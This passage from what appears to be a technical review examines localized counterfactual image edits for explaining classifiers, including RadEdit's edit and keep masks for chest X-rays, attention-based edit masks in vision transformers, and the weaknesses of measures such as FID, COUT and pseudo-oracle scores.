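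Without that last step, the mean squared error outside the region was 0.011, and the FID for smiles rose from 2.2 to 3.5. With it, the error is zero, but this only confirms that the pasting worked. Zeng and colleagues point out that a zero error doesn't show that the region was the right one or that the picture is continuous at the border. The flip rate was 99.6% with or without pasting, so the stray background changes weren't what flipped this classifier, at least on average.

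*Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* compares editing pixels with editing a code. The method first edits the code without a mask for at most 25 steps and adds up the gradients. The places with the largest totals become a soft mask, which limits a second round of editing. In a test on 100 photographs of zebras and sorrels, pixel edits altered many background pixels even with a mask, while code edits changed the background less and produced more recognisable features.

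This test is another case where FID can mislead. Masked pixel edits had the best FID, 26.8 against 48.6 for the proposed method, but their COUT was only 0.07 against 0.81, and the images had visible artifacts with no clear meaning. The mask may be one reason, since the pixel version relied on integrated gradients, which gave scattered attributions. Many of the paper's other difference maps compare the edited image with the reconstruction, so they leave out whatever the autoencoder changes by itself.

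The table collects the ImageNet results for a ResNet-50.

| Method | Region | FID, zebra–sorrel | Flip rate, zebra–sorrel | FID, cheetah–cougar | FID, cat breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDCE | none | 84.2 | 88.0% | 71.0 | 102.7 |
| DVCE | none | 33.1 | 57.8% | 46.9 | 46.6 |
| RCSB | fixed | 8.0 | 94.7% | 17.2 | 23.0 |
| ECED | fixed | 63.1 | 98.5% | 47.0 | 44.3 |
| MaskDiME | moving | 32.5 | 99.7% | 37.4 | 36.2 |
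| CLEAR | moving | 24.3 | 99.9% | 21.6 | 26.7 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Luu and colleagues also ran DVCE on these three pairs, but with a different classifier and set of photographs. They got an FID of 124.9 for zebras and sorrels, compared with the 33.1 that Sobieski and colleagues got.

### Edit masks and keep masks

All of these methods divide the picture into a part that may change and a part that may not. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor et al., 2024) found this division too crude for chest X-rays. The paper set out to test whether medical models would fail on kinds of patients that were rare in the training data, by editing existing X-rays to show such patients. Its generator, a latent diffusion model trained on 487,680 chest X-rays, had learned the correlations in that collection.

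One of these involves pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray, so the two usually appear together. When Pérez-García and colleagues asked for an edit to remove the pneumothorax, it tended to remove the drain as well.

In a first test without a mask, which used LANCE's approach with hand-written prompts, removing signs of COVID-19 from X-rays also changed the letters that mark the patient's left or right side and reduced the contrast. In one X-ray, the pneumothorax remained but came to look like a wire, and parts of an abdomen, a face and arms appeared at the edges.

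Pérez-García and colleagues suggest that the worst of these artifacts arise because the generator had never trained on X-rays from the collections they were editing. When it redraws one of these images, it also changes the style to match the X-rays it was trained on.

The RadEdit paper measured the damage by adding pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) to healthy X-rays and having a segmentation model trace the lungs. If the edit leaves the lungs in place, the traced outline should still match the reference outline for the original X-ray. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the overlap was 95.5 for unedited X-rays, about 80 after mask-free editing, and 93.9 after editing with RadEdit, the paper's own method.

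DiffEdit, an earlier method, uses a single mask, which it computes by comparing the generator's predictions for the old and new descriptions. The overlap between its masks and the true outline of the pneumothorax was only 18.4, and the masks often included the drain because the generator associates drains with pneumothorax.

Even an accurate mask can leave an artifact at its edge. Pérez-García and colleagues gave DiffEdit an accurate outline of a lung and asked for consolidation, in which fluid or tissue fills part of the lung and makes it look white on an X-ray. In a real X-ray, the white area would blur into the edge of the heart. DiffEdit could change only the area inside the outline, so it left a dark line between the lung and the heart.

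RadEdit therefore uses two masks. The edit mask marks what should change, and the keep mask marks what must stay. Whatever lies in neither may adjust so that the picture fits together. At each step, RadEdit applies classifier-free guidance only inside the edit mask:

n̂ = n̂(no text) + w · m_edit ∘ (n̂(text) − n̂(no text))

A weight of w = 15 makes the instruction strong there, and elsewhere the generator continues without instructions. After the step, RadEdit restores the protected area:

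z_{t−1} = m_keep ∘ (saved code of the original) + (1 − m_keep) ∘ (new code)

The saved codes come from an inversion that records the noise needed at each step to reconstruct the original image. Using DDIM inversion instead lowered the overlap in the lung test from 93.9 to 86.2. Where the two masks cover the same area, the keep mask takes precedence because RadEdit applies it last.

For the pneumothorax, the edit mask outlines the collapsed area and the keep mask outlines the drain. The strong instruction can't affect the rest of the chest, and the drain stays in the image regardless of what the generator has learned about it.

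The free area helps RadEdit avoid the visible line, but it weakens the argument for region constraints. If a score changes after an edit, the cause may lie inside the edit mask or in the area that was free to adjust. The keep mask isn't exact either, because RadEdit applies it to a code in which each position represents 8 × 8 pixels, and the decoder then redraws the whole image.

### Three stress tests

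Each test compares a model that Pérez-García and colleagues expected to fail with one they expected to cope. The second model is a check on artifacts, because if poor editing caused the first model's failure, the second should fail too.

The first test used two classifiers that had learned to detect COVID-19. One learned from a collection in which all positive X-rays came from one source and all negative ones from another, so it could succeed by recognising the source. The better classifier learned from positive and negative X-rays from the same source. The researchers then removed the signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 of the positive X-rays in the first collection and left the marks of the source in place. The keep mask covered everything outside the edit mask, so the test worked like an ordinary single-mask edit.

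The second test removed the pneumothorax and kept the drain. Only 16 real test images showed a drain without a pneumothorax, and editing produced about 630 more. The better model had learned to outline the pneumothorax as well as detect it, so it couldn't rely on the drain as easily.

The third test used two models that trace the lungs, one trained mostly on healthy patients and the other on a much larger and more varied set. The researchers added edema, pacemakers or consolidation to healthy X-rays and compared the traced lungs with the original outlines.

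| Test | Model | Real pictures | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 removed (accuracy) | expected to fail | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| | expected to cope | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax removed, drain kept (accuracy) | expected to fail | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| | expected to cope | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| Edema added (overlap) | expected to fail | 97.4 | 93.8 |
| | expected to cope | 95.5 | 93.9 |
| Pacemaker added (overlap) | expected to fail | 97.4 | 85.0 |
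| | expected to cope | 95.5 | 87.3 |
| Consolidation added (overlap) | expected to fail | 97.4 | 85.9 |
| | expected to cope | 95.5 | 88.1 |

The first two results are strong. A classifier that predicts COVID-19 in 94.5% of X-rays that show no signs of it is plainly using something else, and the other classifier's steady accuracy makes it unlikely that the edits left signs of the disease or badly damaged the images. But all the edited images in these tests are free of the disease, so a model that seldom predicts disease would also do well on them. Also, a model that has learned to ignore the style of the source may ignore an artifact that affects the other model.

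The third result is less clear. For pacemakers, the overlap fell by 12.4 points in one model and 8.2 in the other, and for consolidation by 11.5 and 7.4. The smaller drops are about two-thirds the size of the larger ones, so that share may have nothing to do with narrow training data. Pérez-García and colleagues suspect that some of the drop comes from edits that moved the edge of the lung, so the original outline no longer fit. A second measure, the distance between the outlines, separates the models better. For pacemakers, it grew by 43.7 in one and 17.9 in the other.

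Before the tests, they used a network trained on X-rays and reports to discard edits in which the change in the picture didn't match the change in the description. They acknowledge that this filter can't detect the kinds of artifacts that LANCE and DiffEdit produce.

### Protecting a feature without outlining it

A keep mask requires someone to outline the drain in every X-ray. *DeCoDEx* (Fathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) instead protects a known confounder, such as medical devices in a chest X-ray, with a separate classifier that recognises it. This detector and the classifier under study guide the diffusion model together. For example, the classifier's gradient pushes the image towards "no fluid around the lung" while the detector's gradient pushes it towards keeping the device.

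A detector can work where outlines can't, for instance when the confounder is faint, spread over the picture or in front of the disease. But it protects the drain less strictly than a keep mask does, because the edit only has to preserve the detector's score for "device present", not the drain itself. The drain could move or turn into a different device without lowering that score, and in principle a faint adversarial pattern could keep the score high after the drain has gone. Both approaches protect only the confounders that someone has thought of.

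### Seams and shared regions

The dark line DiffEdit left beside the heart is visible, but a seam can also follow the region's whole outline and be too faint to notice. In an invented example, the brightness is 0.60 just outside the border and 0.50 just inside. A hard mask produces a jump of 0.10 between neighbouring pixels. Blending the two pictures over ten pixels reduces this to steps of 0.01.

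Each pixel in the blended band mixes the old picture with the new one, so fine patterns such as feathers may overlap or fade there, and only pixels beyond the band are guaranteed to be unchanged. Inpainting networks reduce these problems at the source by painting content that fits the surroundings, but they need enough surroundings to do so. RCSB's network was trained on holes covering at most 30% of the picture, and Sobieski and colleagues found that its results began to worsen at about 40%.

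It's unclear how much seams affect a classifier's output. Pérez-García and colleagues show the dark line in an example but didn't measure a model's response to it, and Zeng and colleagues didn't test the border that pasting creates. A tester could estimate the effect by pasting the unedited reconstruction into the same region of the original. Any change in the score would then come from the reconstruction and its border.

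A more basic limit of masks is that they can't separate features in the same place, and features often share a place. An edit confined to the jay's head may still change the beak, the eye and the crest together, and even a smaller mask can't separate the beak's colour from its shape. In X-rays, even different organs and objects share pixels, because the image flattens a three-dimensional body. RadEdit assumes that correlated features mostly don't overlap. When they do, Pérez-García and colleagues suggest editing three-dimensional CT scans and then computing X-rays from the edited scans.

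Some features also extend beyond any sensible region. A smile changes the cheeks and eyes as well as the mouth, so a mask that covers only the mouth produces a smiling mouth in a serious face. The portrait experiments provide some evidence of this. One measure records how far an edit departs from the way facial attributes normally vary together, and lower is better. For smiles on the larger portraits, it was 1.8 for DiME, which can change the whole picture, and 2.3 for CLEAR, 2.7 for MaskDiME and 3.2 for RCSB. *MaskDiME* suggests that the local constraint may be responsible for its higher values. Every pixel outside the mask is real, but the classifier is still responding to a combination of features that was rare in its training data.

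## Can a vision transformer's attention choose where to edit?

So far, the edit masks have come from a person, a segmentation model or the classifier's gradient. A vision transformer's attention weights seem to take less work to obtain, because the model already computes them every time it classifies a picture. A tester could find the squares of the jay photograph with the most weight and have an inpainting model repaint only those. This makes sense only if the classifier's decision depends on those squares, and the evidence for that is mixed.

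Most vision transformers add a class token to the patch tokens. It doesn't represent any square. It collects information from the other tokens in every layer, and the network computes the class scores from its final state. The attention weights in a layer are

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

The formula is the same as in prompt-to-prompt editing, except that the query vectors in Q and the key vectors in K, all of length d, both come from the image's own tokens. QKᵀ has one entry for every pair of tokens, which is large when one token's query matches the other's key. Dividing by √d keeps these entries from growing with the length of the vectors, and the softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer then mixes the tokens' value vectors, V, using these weights. The class token's row of A gives its weight for each patch, and people usually display this row as the attention map.

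Turning the map into an edit takes five steps:

1. Read the class token's weights, usually in the last layer.
2. Keep the patches with the highest weights.
3. Enlarge each of them to the pixels it covers.
4. Soften the border of the resulting region.
5. Inpaint the region.

With 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, keeping 10 allows edits to 5.1% of the image. If the ten patches are scattered, a soft border that extends 4 pixels outwards increases this to 11.5%, because each patch grows to 24 × 24 pixels. Ten scattered patches also have 640 pixels of border, compared with 224 for a compact block of two by five, so seams can appear in more places.

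Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, use a similar method without inpainting. They wanted to stop models that process both text and pictures from classifying a post as sarcastic because of an incidental object, such as a ceramic mug, that often appeared in sarcastic training examples. They take attention from a model's late layers, rescale it, increase its contrast, smooth it and enlarge it to the size of the picture. They then blend the result with the picture, which hides the main content and leaves the context. Some of these pictures turn out badly, so another network selects which ones to use.

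### Attention rollout

ViT-B, a common vision transformer, has 12 layers, each of which runs 12 attention computations, called heads, in parallel. A single picture therefore produces 144 attention maps. The last layer's maps show only the final step, in which the class token draws on tokens that already contain information from all over the picture.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, tries to trace the weights back to the original patches. It averages the heads in each layer, averages the result with the identity matrix I, and multiplies the layers together:

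rollout = Â_last · … · Â₂ · Â₁, where Â = (A + I)/2

The identity matrix represents the skip connection, which carries each token past the attention step unchanged.

A network with two layers, a class token and two patches is enough to show what this does. Suppose that in the last layer, the class token gives weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 to itself, patch 1 and patch 2. The layer below has these weights:

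| | Class token | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Patch 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Patch 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Averaging with the identity turns the class token's row in the last layer into (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The rows of the lower layer become (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.05, 0.75, 0.2) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9). Multiplying gives

patch 1: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.27

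patch 2: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.35

and 0.38 for the class token itself. The last layer preferred patch 2 by three to one, and rollout almost removes that preference. The reason is that the class token had already taken most of its information from patch 1 in the layer below.

This method is reasonable, but its result depends on assuming that the skip connection always carries half of the information. Without the skip connection, the same weights would give 0.28 for patch 1 and 0.60 for patch 2. In a real network, the share varies across layers and images.

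Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, raise two other objections to rollout. Averaging the heads can hide one head's clear pattern when several others spread their attention evenly. Rollout also doesn't use the classifier's output, so a tester gets the same map whether they want to turn a jay into a bulbul or a magpie.

### Do high weights mark what the decision depends on?

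There are good reasons to doubt that attention weights can identify the right patches to edit. The layer multiplies each patch's weight by its value vector, so a patch with a high weight can still contribute little. Suppose one patch has a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 1. The first adds a vector of length 0.06, and the second adds one of length 0.2, more than three times as long. Later layers may also not use what a patch has added.

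The debate began with text models, where critics observed that shuffling the attention weights often leaves the prediction unchanged. Others replied that attention can be one explanation of a model's behaviour without being the only one. For an edit mask, the narrower question is whether changing the squares with high weights affects the score more than changing other squares.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, designed a test that comes close to this. They sort the pixels by their importance on a map and divide them into ten equal groups. They fill one group at a time with the image's average colour and record how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Then they compare every pair of groups. If the group that the map ranks higher also causes the larger fall, the difference in importance counts in the map's favour, and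 otherwise it counts against it:

score = (sum of differences in favour − sum of differences against) / sum of all differences

Suppose three groups have importances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and filling them lowers the probability by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.05. The first and second groups are in the wrong order, so we subtract the difference in their importances, 0.3. The other two pairs are in the right order, so we add their differences, 0.5 and 0.2. Dividing by the sum of all three differences gives a score of (0.7 − 0.3)/1.0 = 0.4. A perfect map scores 1 and a random one about 0.

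The table gives average scores for three vision transformers on ImageNet. Grad-CAM is a heat map of a late layer's features, weighted by the gradient of the class score. The twenty-group column is closer to the edit-mask case because each group covers 5% of the image, about the same area as ten patches.

| Map | Ten groups | Twenty groups |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 0.18 | 0.14 |
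| Attention rollout | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Last-layer attention combined with gradients | 0.38 | not reported |
| All layers' attention combined with gradients | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Attention alone carries only a little information about what matters. Gradients alone do no better here, but combining the two works much better than using either alone. This may be because attention indicates where the network takes information from, while the gradient indicates whether that information affects the class in question.

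The test is an imperfect guide to edit masks because it scores the whole ranking, whereas a mask uses only the top of it. It also fills regions with a flat colour, so some of the measured effect may be missingness bias. That bias is probably worse in the more common tests, which remove pixels progressively, starting with the top-ranked ones. In a photograph of a linnet, a songbird, removing 30% of the pixels lowered the classifier's confidence by more than 0.9, even in random order. Wu and colleagues found that random maps did about as well on such tests as several established methods, and sometimes better.

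A test with a known answer avoids part of this problem. In *VISION DIFFMASK*, Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to count the red squares in a 3 × 3 grid of coloured squares, and it made no errors. To count correctly, the network has to use either all the red squares or all the others. Rollout, Grad-CAM and a method that combines attention with gradients each highlighted some other set of squares in at least some grids.

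They also removed patches from small photographs of animals and vehicles, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked. For rollout, the total change in the classifier's output was 23.5 in one order and 26.1 in the other, so the ranking was close to useless. For the method with gradients, the two totals were 50.5 and 31.2.

Their own method learns which patches it can hide without changing the output. A small set of extra networks reads the transformer's internal states and chooses the patches to keep, and the training minimises

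number of patches kept, subject to: change in the output ≤ m

where m is a small tolerance. The hidden patches get a learned filling instead of black. On the counting task this method picked a correct set every time. However, it is trained to preserve a decision, while an edit mask has to leave room for changing one.

The counting task shows why the squares that explain an answer can differ from the squares that must be edited to change it. Suppose the grid has three red squares and the tester wants the network to answer "four". A mask over the red squares would correctly explain the answer "three", but no edit inside it can produce a fourth red square, so the mask has to include a square that isn't red. Attention maps can likewise miss the square that needs editing.

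### High attention on the background

Some of the highest attention weights fall on squares with no visible connection to the object. In the linnet photograph, Wu and colleagues found that several groups of pixels with fairly high last-layer attention had almost no effect on the prediction. They suspect the network was attending to irrelevant objects and background.

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, checked how often the most important pixel on a map lies on the labelled object. For ViT-L, a large vision transformer, the figure was 15% with rollout and 50% with Grad-CAM. For DeiT3, a similarly sized model trained differently, it was 3% with rollout and 70% with Grad-CAM. Objects in ImageNet photographs usually fill much more than 3% of the picture, so picking a random pixel would probably have worked better than rollout on DeiT3.

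A peak on the background isn't necessarily a mistake, because the classifier may rely on the background. But rollout also did badly when they measured how much its top-ranked pixels affected the class score. In one test, they removed the top-ranked pixels first. In the other, they started from a blurred picture and restored the top-ranked pixels first. They averaged the class score over the steps of each test. A good map gives a low average in the first test and a high one in the second. For ViT-L, the second average minus the first was 21.4 percentage points for Grad-CAM and −11.6 for rollout.

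One likely cause is that a token doesn't keep representing only its own patch of the image. Izadi and colleagues report that in the early layers, patches increasingly attend to other patches of the same object, but after the middle layers this preference weakens and information from the rest of the scene mixes in. By the last layer, a token that started as a patch of sky may contain information about the bird. If the class token attends to it for that information, the attention map will highlight the patch of sky, but repainting that patch would leave the bird unchanged.

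The results vary with the model and the dataset. On the same measure, rollout scored 4.8 for CLIP's image encoder and 10.9 for DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. On photographs of Mexican buildings in four styles, Ayyar and colleagues even found that rollout beat Grad-CAM, with a difference of about 50 points against 41 for Grad-CAM. Buildings often fill most of the frame, which may leave less background for rollout to highlight.

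### Better maps from attention

Several recent methods keep attention but add information about the output. The one by Ayyar and colleagues traces each head through the layers separately and keeps only values well above that head's average:

keep a value if it is at least μ + K · σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's values, and K sets how unusual a value must be. Each head gets a mask of ones and zeros, and the method adds up the masks, giving more weight to heads with a higher peak. This raised the difference on the photographs of buildings from 50 points to 54, and multiplying the attention by the target class's gradient raised it to 60.

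*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) presents GradSkip, which replaces both of rollout's averages. Instead of giving the skip connection a fixed half, GradSkip computes the connection's share from gradients for each picture and layer. It also weights the heads by how strongly their attention falls on tokens with large gradients and by how concentrated their attention is. On the same kind of removal-and-restoration test, where the maximum score is 1, GradSkip scored 0.45 on ViT-B. It scored 0.33 when it weighted the heads by concentration alone and 0.35 when it weighted them by gradients alone.

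These results agree with the table above. A tester who wants a mask from a transformer should combine attention with the gradient of the target class, which requires access to the weights but little computation. GradSkip needs about as much computation as the least demanding gradient methods.

### Testing each patch directly

An attention map shows only indirectly what a patch does. Researchers can also intervene on each patch and measure the effect. Kang and colleagues did this by dropping one token at a time, but this method can miss clues repeated across patches.

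Izadi and colleagues do the reverse in a method called CAAP (causal attribution via activation patching). They run the classifier on the photograph and on a blank image and save the tokens at every layer. For each patch, they insert its tokens from the photograph into the run on the blank image and see how high the target class's score becomes:

importance of patch p = score(blank image with the photograph's tokens at p)

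The inserted tokens come from the first two-thirds of the layers. By then a patch's token contains information from the rest of its object, which makes it more useful than a lone square of pixels on a blank background. Stopping before the last layers avoids most of the mixing with the background. A single patch often has too little effect, so the method also inserts its immediate neighbours. Each patch can have its own class token, so all the patches fit into one additional run of the network.

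For ViT-L, CAAP scored 30.8 on the difference between restoring and removing pixels, compared with 21.4 for Grad-CAM. CAAP also scored highest for CLIP and DINOv2, but for DeiT3 it scored 33.3 and a gradient-based method scored 35.8.

Unlike attention weights, CAAP measures an effect, but it still has drawbacks as a source of edit masks. The blank background is an unusual input, and a patch that matters only together with another patch may seem unimportant on its own. Including the neighbours blurs the map to about three patches in each direction. The method intervenes early enough to limit mixing, but a token from the middle of the network still isn't the same as the pixels in its square.

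These studies rank pixels or patches but don't repaint them, so they don't show whether an attention mask leads to better edits than a gradient mask or a random mask of equal area. A direct comparison would give all three masks to the same inpainting model with the same target class and the same random noise. It should also match the masks' shapes, since scattered squares have longer borders than one compact region of the same area. Moving a copy of the attention mask to a random place in the picture would give a random mask with the same area and outline.

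The flip rate would be a poor measure for comparing ways to choose where to edit, since RCSB flipped the classifier's decisions nearly as often when it edited random regions as when it edited chosen ones. Comparing how much the target class's score rises for a given amount of change to the image would be more informative.

### Attention from another network

If the classifier under study is a convolutional network or an online service, a tester can run a separate vision transformer on the photograph and use its attention instead. The resulting map may outline the main object well, and because it doesn't depend on the classifier, it can't be biased toward the classifier's weak spots. But it contains no information about what the classifier uses, so a mask based on it may leave out a feature the classifier relies on.

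Even an attention map from the same network can come from a different task. In *Beyond Spurious Signals*, the model produces its map while writing a neutral description of the picture, because Wu, Huang and Wu worried that a question about sarcasm would bias the map. The map therefore shows what the model attends to when it describes a picture, which may not be what makes it answer "sarcastic".

Image editors also use attention, such as the cross-attention that prompt-to-prompt editing copies. The attention for the word "beard" shows where the editor is likely to draw a beard, which can help keep the edit local regardless of what the classifier responds to.

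### Causal-Adapter

The editor's attention is useful for choosing where to edit only if each word's map covers the right place. *Causal-Adapter* (2026) shows how much this matters. It keeps Stable Diffusion's weights fixed and adds a trainable module that lets users set attributes such as age or baldness directly. A causal graph specifies which attributes affect others, so making someone older in a portrait, for example, can also make them bald.

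One motivation was that written prompts gave unstable results. With null-text inversion, the word "old" failed to age a face where "aged" succeeded, but with a different caption for the original photograph, "old" succeeded and "aged" failed. One "old" edit added glasses and another didn't. *Causal-Adapter* attributes part of this to the attention maps, which can shift when the wording changes slightly.

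The plain version of the module adds the attribute values to the image code. Its attention maps are poor, and edits spill over into other attributes. Two additions improve them. The first gives every attribute its own token in the prompt:

token for attribute i = cᵢ + gᵢ(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the attribute's value, such as the person's age group, and training adjusts both the vector cᵢ and the function gᵢ. The second addition is a training penalty that pushes the tokens of different attributes apart. With both additions, the maps for age, gender, beard and baldness highlight separate parts of the face.

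For a local edit, the method replaces only the attention of the attribute the user changes. The table shows the results for 400 portraits. The age score measures whether a separate classifier finds the requested age in the edited picture. It is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

| Version | Age score, whole-image edit | Age score, local edit | FID, whole-image edit | FID, local edit |
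|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 38.2 | 28.1 | 31.6 | 33.8 |
| With attribute tokens | 48.5 | 49.4 | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| With tokens and penalty | 58.8 | 57.1 | 31.5 | 31.2 |

Local editing with poor maps made the plain version less effective and less realistic. With good maps, it lowered the full version's score on age by 1.7 points and slightly improved the FID.

The gain in realism was larger on the full test set, where the FID fell from 8.2 to 5.2. But the score for baldness edits fell from 58.8 to 51.4, and the score for beards from 52.1 to 48.2. The edited pictures also stayed closer to the originals, so part of the improvement in FID may reflect smaller changes, as with pixel masks.

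Local editing can also block changes that the causal graph predicts. When the user changed a person's age, the score for whether baldness matched the graph's prediction dropped from 59.2 to 38.7. In brain scans, editing total brain volume raised the error in the size of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, from 0.03 to 0.10. Presumably the method had kept the old attention for attributes that should also have changed. This is a problem for simulating how a patient ages, but it helps when testing whether a classifier responds to wrinkles, because the hair should stay the same.

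The additions also helped with bearded women, a combination that C-VCE had suppressed. When the plain version added beards to women, it tended to make their faces more masculine. In the published examples, the full version did not.

### Organ masks for chest X-rays

*Mask-Guided Attention Regulation for Anatomically Consistent Counterfactual CXR Synthesis* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reverses the procedure for chest X-rays by using a mask to control the editor's attention. A segmentation network outlines the lungs, and the written request determines which part to edit, such as the left lung.

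Self-attention in the editor lets every part of the image influence every other, so adding a small patch of disease can distort ribs or the outline of the heart. The method multiplies the self-attention map S by the organ mask M, scaled down to the resolution of each layer:

S_new = S ∘ M

A second step strengthens the attention of the words that describe the disease inside the target region, during the first 40% of the denoising steps:

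A_new = A ∘ (1 + 1.5 · Ω)

Ω is a smoothed map of the target region. If Ω is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, attention inside it grows by a factor of 2.5. A word that had 30% of its attention there would then have 0.75/(0.75 + 0.70) ≈ 52% there. A third step adjusts the noisy code slightly to concentrate the attention further.

Zhang and colleagues removed each step in turn. Without the organ mask, structural similarity (where 1 means identical) fell from 0.80 to 0.76. Without the stronger disease words, confidence that the requested disease was present fell from 0.71 to 0.66, while structural similarity stayed the same. Removing the third step lowered both measures by 0.01. The complete method reached slightly higher confidence than the best rival (0.709 against 0.701), but the rival had a better, lower FID (28.4 against 29.0). These gaps are small, and the comparison includes no margins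 of error.

The experiment suggests that attention can help confine an edit to a region chosen by some other method. Attention confines the edit less strictly than a pixel mask does, because the editor's other layers still pass information between neighbouring positions and the decoder redraws the whole X-ray.

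## How can one tell an explanation from an artifact?

Researchers usually evaluate edits with scores averaged over many images. These scores help compare methods, but most can't distinguish an explanation from an artifact.

### The usual measures

| Measure | What it is | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | The share of edited images that the classifier assigns to the target class | Whether the picture changed in a way a person could name |
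| FID | The distance between the edited images and the originals, each taken as a set | Whether each edit fits its own original |
| Split FID | The same, but with the edits from one half of the photographs and the originals from the other | The same, although unchanged pixels distort it less |
| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | The distance between the features that a vision network computes for two images | Whether the difference is the intended one |
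| S³ (SimSiam similarity) | The cosine similarity between feature vectors of the original and the edited image, from a network trained without labels | Changes too faint to affect that network |
| COUT | How early the decision changes as the edited pixels enter the original, largest changes first | Whether those pixels show anything meaningful |

For FID, a vision network first turns each image into a list of features. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average lists for the two sets, and the matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together, then

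FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2√(Σ₁Σ₂))

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Nothing in the formula links an edited image to its own original. A generator could therefore return realistic pictures that have nothing to do with the originals and still get a good FID, as Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, point out. Splitting the photographs doesn't change this.

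Whether a higher or lower LPIPS value is better depends on what it is used to measure. Jeanneret and colleagues average it over pairs of edits to measure how diverse the edits are, so higher is better. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) uses it to compare a picture with its reconstruction, so lower is better.

COUT follows two probabilities while the edited pixels enter the original in stages. Luu and colleagues define it as

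COUT = (area under the target class's curve) − (area under the original class's curve)

which lies between −1 and 1. Suppose there are only two classes and an edit raises the target's probability from 0.1 to 0.9. If the probability is already 0.8 after the first quarter of the pixels and 0.9 after the second, COUT is 0.55. If it is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 after the first three quarters, COUT is −0.35, although the finished edit is equally convincing to the classifier.

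### Good scores for an adversarial pattern

Hvilshøj and colleagues tested whether such measures favour the right edits. They changed portraits to flip a make-up classifier, once by adjusting pixels along the classifier's gradient and once with a generative model. The gradient method made tiny, unrealistic changes, much like an adversarial attack. It flipped 96% of the decisions, with changes less than a quarter as large as the generative model's (147 against 684, measured as the sum of absolute changes plus the Euclidean distance). Judged by flip rate and distance alone, the gradient method looks excellent despite its unrealistic edits.

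The generative model had the better FID here, at 98 against 206. On handwritten digits, however, the gradient method had the better FID, at 25 against 38, even though a person could hardly recognise the target digit in its pictures. Hvilshøj and colleagues computed FID with features from their own small network, so the standard version might behave differently. The two methods also explained different classifiers, but this matters less because the experiment tested the measures.

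An adversarial pattern can do well on the other measures too. Its S³ will be close to 1 if the picture hardly changes. Its COUT will also be high if a few pixels carry most of its effect, because COUT depends only on the scores of the classifier that the pattern exploits. The masked pixel edits of zebras described earlier had a COUT of only 0.07, though. Still, a method can flip decisions, stay close to the original and change few pixels without showing a viewer anything.

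### A second classifier as judge

One remedy is a pseudo-oracle, a second classifier that judges whether the edit worked. If g is this classifier, then

oracle score = share of edited images for which f(x') = g(x')

Hvilshøj and colleagues count only the edits that flipped f's decision, because otherwise an edit that changed neither model's decision would count as agreement. Like Bender and Morik, they assume that adversarial changes rarely carry over to another network.

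The oracle score separated the two methods well on the digits, at 48% for the gradient method and 92% for the generative model, but much less on the portraits, at 83% and 90%. The score also depends on the oracle. Training a new oracle on pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 instead of 0 to 1 raised the score for the same gradient edits of digits from 48% to 73%. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) calls the score a "cheap though not perfect proxy" for human judgement.

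The check fails when both models share a weakness. Suppose a classifier and its pseudo-oracle both learned to detect enlarged hearts from X-rays in which most of the affected patients had pacemakers. An edit that removes the pacemaker but leaves the heart unchanged may change both outputs to "normal". A tester who trusts the pseudo-oracle would wrongly conclude that the heart in the picture had shrunk.

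An oracle without the classifier's adversarial weakness can wrongly reject an explanation. It would still detect the enlarged heart and count the edit as a failure, even though the edit correctly shows that the classifier relies on pacemakers. A good oracle can test whether the picture now shows the target class, but not whether the edit explains the classifier. Training the second network to imitate the classifier, as Bender and Morik did, avoids this problem because the imitation should learn the same shortcut, but it may also learn the same adversarial weakness.

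A pseudo-oracle can even rank two editors in the wrong order. Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues, in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, used a simulator to make pairs of brain images that differ only in a small local deformation. For every original, they therefore had the correct edited image. They trained two generative models, HVAE and MACAW, to add the deformation. If z is the correct change in the pixels and z̃ is the change the model made, then

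effectiveness E = (z̃ · z) / ‖z‖²

amplification A = √(‖z̃‖² − E²‖z‖²)

E is 1 when the model makes the full intended change, and A measures the size of everything else it changed. In a two-pixel image, an intended change of (10, 0) and an actual change of (9, 4) give E = 0.9 and A = 4.

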